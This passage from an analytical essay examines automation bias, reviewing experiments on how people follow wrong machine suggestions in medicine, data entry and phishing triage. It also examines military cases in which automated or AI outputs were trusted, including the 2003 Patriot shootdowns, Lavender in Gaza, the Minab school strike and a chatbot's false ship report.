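Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later explained this mainly in terms of attention. Someone with several tasks tends to neglect the one a machine is already handling. Fatigue, complexity and emergencies make this worse, according to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, participants relied more on the AI's suggestions under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance.

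A simpler explanation is that people follow the machine to save effort. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to use all the evidence they have. In the river example, an analyst can read the flag on the rail yard in two seconds but needs several minutes to open the image and count the trucks.

People also tend to work less hard on a task they share, and some may treat the software as a colleague who has already done the checking. An analyst can leave the checking to a reviewer, and the reviewer can leave it to software that has compared the draft with the tradecraft standards. Recent experiments provide little evidence about this diffusion of responsibility because most of them test one person working alone at a screen.

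The last explanation is that people learn to trust a system because it is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 labels and found every one correct will reasonably conclude that checking is a poor use of time. But a system with an error rate of 1.5 per cent could still produce 200 correct labels in a row, and on the longer of the two triage queues described earlier it would produce about 16 wrong labels a day.

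### Wrong suggestions in medicine and data entry

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students in their last two years of training prescribed for nine patients in a simulated system, with correct warnings, incorrect warnings or none. Compared with no warnings, correct warnings reduced the prescribing errors that students failed to notice by 38 to 47 per cent, and incorrect warnings increased them by 25 to 33 per cent. Students accepted false warnings in 66 per cent of cases in the simplest scenarios and 52 per cent in the most complex, which is hard to explain by overload alone.

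Wrong machine advice can also mislead qualified specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 (30 per cent) were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Years of practice at the task therefore gave only partial protection. The system was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists err in a hospital.

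*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on what happens when correcting the machine takes work. In it, 2,784 people recruited online checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Everyone saw the same ten tables. At random, some people had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The researchers also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and offered half the participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth.

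People who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions, as the saved-effort explanation predicts, but also rejected fewer right ones. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68 per cent for this group and 66 per cent for the rest, with no difference in a fuller statistical model. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference.

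Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on AI at least a week earlier, and those who were more sceptical were more accurate. They caught more of the wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more of the right ones. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been more accurate because they were more careful people.

Detection rates varied most by the kind of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of garbled numbers, about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, and 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Motivation and vigilance don't help much when a person doesn't know enough to recognise an error.

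### Cadets, the public and unfamiliar aircraft

Two linked experiments come closer to military intelligence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing and tail shape, practised on five, and then identified ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The AI or analyst was described as either extensively tested or still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

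They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. The results fit that, though the effect is modest. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the range and 16 per cent at the top. The estimate at the top is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The measure also counts every switch, including switches to the right answer, so it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

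In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 university-educated members of the earlier sample aged 25 or under. The comparison covered only the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

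Those percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets still did better by about the same ratio.

It is less clear why the cadets differed from the public. Cadets study military technology and AI, and they scored far higher on the AI questions. But neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice after controlling for group. Cadets also got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, but practice scores did not predict the error either. The difference may come from some other part of cadets' training, or from the kind of person who gets into West Point. The public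 took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The sample sizes make that figure doubtful. Each person saw five easier aircraft and had a four-in-nine chance of AI advice on each, which would give about 1,560 trials with advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The analysis covers 1,592 and 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People who kept a right first answer in those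 trials may have been counted as rejecting the AI.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser's description mentioned extensive testing (8.5 per cent of trials against 4.6), which suggests good judgement. The comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate, because chance decided whether the advice was right. Participants who ignored every recommendation would have done no worse, so the experiment cannot show how cadets would treat a system that is right nineteen times in twenty.

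### What ordering a queue does, and what verdicts add

The experiment closest to a triage queue was in computer security. Employees at large companies report hundreds of suspicious emails, and security analysts must find the few that are phishing, attempts to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening harmful software. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that sorts these reports. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

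The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so to test how people respond to its mistakes, Bono reversed its verdict on some emails and attached a plausible justification to each. Each of 167 professional analysts then judged a queue of 25 emails, made up of four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one malicious email wrongly labelled harmless, and one harmless email wrongly labelled malicious.

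The experiment randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. The 56 in the aware group saw the five flagged emails first, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono told them that about 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. The 59 in the blind group saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had arranged them. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

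In Bono's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That figure assumes that analysts never open the emails the agent clears and that the agent makes no mistakes. The product normally works the first way, but analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails. The agent did make no mistakes on the original 93 emails. By the same calculation for the blind group, about 83 per cent of the gain came from the ordering and 17 per cent from the verdicts and explanations. With more malicious emails in the stream and an agent that was right 80 per cent of the time, the total gain fell to 3.1 times, with the same split.

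Most of this gain is simple arithmetic. If 11 of 93 emails are malicious and a perfect agent shows an analyst only those 11, each email the analyst opens is 8.5 times as likely to be malicious. The gain per minute is smaller, partly because analysts spent longer on the malicious emails. Ordering the queue saves time only if people stop before the end. When the aware group judged the whole queue, it took about as long as the control group.

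The verdicts had a larger effect on mistakes.

| Email | Analyst's answer | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row matters most for intelligence work. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, people who saw its verdict missed the email nearly three times as often as people who had only the email. False alarms had no statistically significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp them. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, which is too wide to show that people resist false alarms.

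Bono reports these error rates only for the aware and control groups. Wrongly cleared emails always came after the first five in an ordered queue, so the increase could come from their position as well as from the verdict. The blind group's error rate on those emails would show how much each contributed.

A team that samples its rejected items should hide the machine's verdict from whoever reads the sample. Bono infers that there is little point in showing people the cleared emails, because they will mostly agree with the agent, but the same numbers support showing them without the verdict. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80. Analysts confirm 88 per cent of those, which makes 70. If they never open the other 20, the total stays at 70. If they read them with the verdict attached, they catch about 11 more. Without it, they should catch about 17 more, for a total of 87.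 The team should expect false alarms, since the control group wrongly called 35 per cent of correctly cleared emails malicious. Readers may also become less alert in a real reject pile, where malicious emails are much rarer than in the trial.

### When people trust the machine too little

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Most of the nine used either crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or experts doing something unlike their normal work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature comes from participants with no reason to care about the answer.

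Low motivation or lack of expertise could plausibly explain the bias among crowd workers, but Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists on mammograms, and Bono tested security analysts on phishing reports with money at stake. Motivation and expertise probably reduce the bias without removing it. Experts also differ in how easily they can check an answer, and those who can see at a glance that a suggestion is wrong need less effort to reject it.

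The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an automated output despite evidence that following it would give better results. Beck and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall. People often give another chance to a human colleague who makes the same mistake.

When lives are at stake, people can trust machine advice less than human advice. The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real military targeting system, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026),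 in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that more detailed information removed this difference, and that he and his co-researchers found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study. It also measures trust in the software only relative to trust in officers, so participants could still have trusted both too much.

In simulations reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants deciding whether to use lethal force did not always take the AI's output into account, although most researchers in the field assume that people will.

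Telling analysts to be more sceptical, or more trusting, therefore helps only if it corrects the mistake they are actually making. How much they rely on software should depend on how reliable it is. Suppose an analyst answers yes-or-no questions about images and is right 80 per cent of the time alone, while the software is right 95 per cent of the time and errs independently. In 100 images, the software will be right and the analyst wrong about 19 times, and the reverse about 4 times. When they disagree and the analyst has no further evidence, deferring is correct in 19 cases out of 23. Now suppose the adversary starts using a new camouflage and the software's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, while the analyst's is unchanged. The software is then right in only 12 disagreements out of 44, so the analyst should stop deferring, but the fall in accuracy is hard to notice.

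The right amount of reliance also depends on how serious an error is. In the phishing trial, an analyst who accepted the agent's verdict on all 20 cleared emails would have been right 19 times and earned 19 points. At the error rates in the table, the aware group would average about 18.5 points on those emails and the control group 15.7, so never checking was the best policy under the trial's scoring. If finding the malicious email were worth 100 points instead of four, the control group would average about 95 and the aware group 70, while the analyst who never checked would still earn 19. An experimenter who counts every accepted error as bias will miss this difference.

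### Tests of countermeasures

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI programs that audit software, cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and that forming a view first can make their decisions more accurate. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered before seeing the machine's advice. This may be one reason they followed wrong advice less often than the radiologists and security analysts did, although the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

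Committing to a judgement before seeing the machine's advice takes time, and it only works on items that people see. An analyst can study the drone's image of the rail yard before looking at the software's label, but cannot form an opinion on 100,000 reports before the filter ranks them, so the method does not solve the triage trap. It is probably best used for the few judgements that could change a decision, and for samples of the items the filter rejected.

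Explanations have a less consistent record. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 56 people chose manoeuvres with the help of an aid that sometimes recommended the worse one. Those who were told more about how the aid worked followed its wrong recommendations 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both groups, people followed wrong recommendations less often than right ones, so they were doing some checking themselves. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants looked for a hostile ship among others. They spent time on the aid's reasoning, but it did not make them more accurate. The study suggests that they may already have been good at diagnosing a ship's behaviour once the aid had pointed to a candidate, and that reading the reasoning may have competed with the task for working memory.

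Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* may explain the inconsistency. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst needs only seconds to check a box drawn around three vehicles, with the time and place of the image. A fluent paragraph on why the neighbour's posture suggests an attack may take as long to check as to write, and can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept the software's recommendations, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

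Early cockpit research offers some evidence that accountability helps. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered, a small prize for the top tenth, had no such effect, but it is a different incentive from having to explain a decision to someone. Neither incentive can give people knowledge they lack. It would be worth testing accountability on analysts who share responsibility with reviewers, where it ought to matter most.

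The remaining remedy is to let people practise with a system that makes errors. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites earlier experiments in which people who had encountered system errors during training checked the system's output more often afterwards. In the annotation experiment, however, three wrong suggestions at the start changed nothing. Those participants had to notice the errors for themselves, and people who don't realise that a suggestion was wrong learn nothing from it. Practice probably needs feedback that shows trainees what the system got wrong.

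A course built entirely around failures might produce analysts who ignore good advice, because people turn sharply against algorithms they have seen fail. Trainees also need to see the system succeed, about as often as it does in real use, and to learn which conditions make it fail. Tests should measure whether trainees accept right advice as well as whether they reject wrong advice, since a course that made people refuse all advice would otherwise look successful.

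Most of these experiments change the screen or the instructions for one person. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that an organisation's training, procedures and policies also affect how much people rely on a machine. One of their cases is the US Army's Patriot missile system. A twelve-minute online survey cannot reproduce the effects of working under such rules for years.

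### How far the results apply to intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts are rarely the subjects of this research. The security analysts in Bono's study are the nearest substitute, because they are professionals who sort a stream of reports in which most items are irrelevant and an adversary wrote some of the rest. But an expert can usually establish within a day whether an email was malicious. An intelligence analyst who judges that a neighbouring state is preparing an attack may wait months to learn whether the judgement was right, and may never know if the state abandons its plan. Intelligence analysts therefore have few chances to learn when to trust their software.

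The advice in these experiments is also simpler than much of what analysts now receive, because it is a label or a number that people can accept or reject. A machine-written summary contains dozens of small choices about what to include and how strongly to word it, and an analyst can correct several sentences and still accept its framing. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling they understood the material well when they had learned the least. Any service that plans to have software draft key judgements should worry about this effect.

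Analysts have some advantages over the typical participant, since they know their subject, care about the result and often have other sources to compare. But they also routinely do two kinds of work that can make people rely more on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche found that people lean more on it when they must predict the future from incomplete data, and that searching through large amounts of text or imagery can tire them into looking only at what the software has highlighted.

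The radiologists' system was wrong in 30 per cent of the cases that counted, and the aircraft advice about half the time. A tool that an agency keeps in service should be wrong much less often, so analysts will have fewer errors to catch. But if constant accuracy makes them trust the tool more, they will probably catch a smaller share of those errors.

A service could measure this on its own staff by copying the phishing trial. It would plant items whose correct labels it knows in a triage queue, give some of them wrong labels, and compare analysts who see the labels with analysts who see only the order and analysts who see neither. A fourth group could judge each item before its label appears. If each analyst met one planted error and the effect was as large as Bono's, about 40 analysts in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect half that size would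 take about 170 in each group, more than many analytic teams have, though planting several errors per analyst would reduce the number. The service would also have to remove every planted item before it reached the database, where a later search could return it as fact.

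## Military cases in which automated outputs were trusted

After a real operation, investigators have to reconstruct what the software produced and what people could see, often from records that armed forces keep secret. Experimenters don't have this problem, because they choose which advice will be wrong. The evidence on the four cases below ranges from a published official inquiry to anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. All four became public because people died or a confrontation nearly happened, so they help to explain how such failures happen but not how often.

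### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its software classifies each track by features such as speed and flight path, and it can launch interceptors at whatever it classifies as a threat. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, and on 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq.

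In the Tornado's case, the software displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading towards the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, the crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

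The F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired though nobody had ordered it to.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched few missiles. The task force counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000 flights. Because friendly aircraft so heavily outnumbered hostile missiles, even that low rate meant that two of the eleven targets, or nearly one in five, were friendly.

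Kahn and colleagues treat the Patriot as an example of commission error and blame the Army's training and procedures as well as the operators. They contrast it with Aegis, a shipboard air-defence system that the Navy operated with more reliance on human judgement. That policy has dangers too. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

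The main facts of the Tornado shootdown are settled, but how much the Patriot crew's trust in the software contributed is less clear. The one check available to them seemed to confirm the threat, so they didn't ignore contrary evidence. The board also criticised the broad criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile, and training that did not focus on recognising false alarms. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but they could have been killed if the missile had been real.

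### Lavender and the target lists in Gaza

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published by *+972 Magazine* and Local Call in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on where the army set the threshold, and one officer said a lower threshold added police and civil defence workers.

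According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then approved the list for general use. Reviewers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check would miss cases where a militant's phone had passed to another man. The officers said the army then bombed many of the people on the list in their homes, often with their families inside.

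The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

Both sides agree that the army had software that combined information about suspected militants, but they disagree about whether officers used the results as a target list and how carefully anyone checked them. Both accounts could be partly true, because the military's reply describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they say people did. Logs showing how long each reviewer kept a file open would largely resolve the disagreement, but the army has not published any. The officers' account also fits poorly with the experiments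 on Israeli personnel described earlier, in which participants were less willing to approve strikes based on information from software than from an officer. But a survey experiment does not reproduce the pressure of the first weeks of a war.

If the sample was representative and the threshold stayed the same, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Reviewing the whole list takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds per name and about 3,080 hours at five minutes per name, which is roughly four working weeks for a team of 20. An army could spare that many people, so if the officers' account is right, the reviews were short largely because of choices about staffing and pace.

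### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps manage strikes. Senior US officials said it helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used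 to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. The Pentagon has not published an answer. The software may have proposed the building, ranked it, or only displayed an entry that people had made years before.

That entry, in the official target database, described the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. This had once been true, but The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting that The Decoder summarises. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building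 several times, but no one updated the record.

The imagery was reportedly seven years old. An image from 2019 should already have shown the fence, so the imagery's age can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody compared the image with the entry, or someone did and kept the old label.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts in the Pentagon's target development software that told users to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is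 unclear whether it also used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November 2026. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and the command kept it. Cohen also found that by early July nobody had ordered the third and final stage of the standard damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage, but another source said the two could have run at the same time. President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive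 report.

There is good evidence that a US strike hit the school and that old information contributed. In March, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to both. The role of AI is much less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the early speculation about AI wrong. Bloomberg later reported, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises that investigation under the title *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The title overstates the finding, since AI was one of four factors and the Pentagon has published nothing. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according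 to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, and the Pentagon holds most of the evidence that could prove it wrong. Still, its position fits most of the reported facts. If the database listed the building as a naval base, software that displayed that label worked as intended, and a person with a paper list could have made the same mistake. AI could still have contributed by producing so many targets that commanders stopped checking them individually, or by making old entries look recent. To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed for this building, who looked at it and for how long.

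Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In Minab, checking was delayed, and Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although officers still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information.

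### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

In spring 2026 an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to analyse a ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the material on board. Before writing the report, the analyst could check the chatbot's answer against the manifest or ask someone who knew the materials. Later readers received a finished intelligence report, and it isn't clear whether they could tell from it that the central claim came from a chatbot.

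American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship but called off the operation after officials worked out that a chatbot had made a mistake, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026) reports that they called it off shortly before it was due to begin.

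CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, so outsiders can't judge how easy the mistake was to spot. Confusing two similar chemical names would be a more understandable error for a chatbot than inventing an item. The Straits Times also did not specify who first doubted the report or why. If a standard review caught the error, the safeguards worked, though late, but the next false report may get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to question it.

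The low base rate was a reason to doubt the chatbot's claim from the start. So few manifests list nuclear weapons components that even a chatbot that seldom misread one would probably raise far more false alarms than correct ones. The analyst may have had other grounds for suspecting this ship, but a specialist should check any rare and serious claim before a boarding party acts on it, whether the claim comes from a chatbot or a person.

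### Sorting the cases by fault

| Case | Wrong output accepted | Alternative never shown | Old data | No time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (the Tornado) | Yes | Partly: the crew lacked the wider air picture | No | Yes: about a minute |
| Lavender | Officers say so; the army disputes it | Unknown | Possibly, where phones had changed hands | Officers describe 20 seconds; the army says analysts must examine each target |
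| Minab | Yes for the database entry; unknown for any AI output | Yes: the analyst's note from 2019 | Yes | Sources describe a rush |
| Chinese ship | Yes | Unknown | No sign of it | Unknown for the analyst; officials found the error in time |

The time pressure in these cases had different causes. An incoming missile would have set the Patriot crew's deadline, which they could not have extended. In Minab the United States chose when to attack a building that could not move, and the fence had stood there for about ten years. More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, which gives an idea of the pace that commanders had chosen. It is not the time anyone had to review a target, because many people worked in parallel and much of the preparation came earlier. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not give people real control when AI shortens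 the time they have to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Speed also increases the number of mistakes, even if the software is no less accurate than people. US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month. Even if 99 per cent had been correctly identified, 130 would have been misidentified. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that commanders mainly use these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that there is very little time to check each one.

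The Minab strike can't be put down to a single fault. A correct database entry would probably have prevented it, and so might a link to the 2019 note or a commander who acted on the warning. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could well have flagged the school. But the existing software had already warned that the information was old, and another flag would help only if commanders had to resolve it before approving a strike. It would also need to be selective, because people soon ignore a warning that appears on half the list.

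The public evidence also does not show whether errors in the Lavender case came from wrong outputs or old data. A name could be wrong because the software scored a person incorrectly or because a phone had changed hands. In the ship case, the error more clearly came from accepting a wrong answer, and training the analyst to check the chatbot against the manifest could have helped. Similar training would have helped less in Minab, where the most useful information was in a system that the target database could not access.

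### What the Airwars study can and cannot establish

Single cases cannot show whether a tool makes targeting safer or more dangerous overall. Shabibi (2026) tries to answer this question in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, using the early history of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's platform. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the programme's computer vision software, which recognises people and vehicles in drone footage and other imagery, reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. US special forces in Somalia used it at Baledogle airbase. The official who led the software's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

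Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The version published with The Intercept is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). These findings do not show that Maven caused the rise, but they are a useful answer to officials and companies who say that AI makes strikes more precise, because anyone making that claim should have figures to support it.

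The main difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in the country in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules could kill more civilians with or without new software. Counts of the dead also depend on how thoroughly deaths are investigated, and human rights groups began to examine the campaign more closely as it grew.

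Suppose a force carried out 40 strikes in the year before it got a new tool and killed 20 civilians, then carried out 80 strikes in the year after and killed 32. Deaths rose by 60 per cent, but deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.4. If the force would have carried out 80 strikes anyway, it would have killed 40 civilians at the old rate, so the tool may have saved eight lives. If the extra 40 strikes happened only because the tool found more targets, the force would otherwise have killed 20 civilians, so the tool added 12 deaths. Deaths per strike therefore can't show whether the tool saved lives, because a tool built to find targets faster may do harm by increasing the number of strikes.

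A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not, in the same country and the same months. It would have to allow for commanders using the software more in difficult cases. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, because the Pentagon classifies how many strikes the software supported. A study could also compare the change in Somalia with the change over the same years in a place with similar rules but no Maven.

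Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's part is better documented. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The software was right that there was a vehicle, but whether it was a threat was a separate judgement, which was wrong if Barakat's account is true. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

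## How to choose what to collect when the answer is uncertain

A second look might have prevented two of these failures. A current image of the Minab building would have shown the fence, and a specialist reading the ship's manifest could have caught the chatbot's mistake. But no service can look at everything twice, so someone must choose which observations are worth the time and resources. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, treats this choice like any other.

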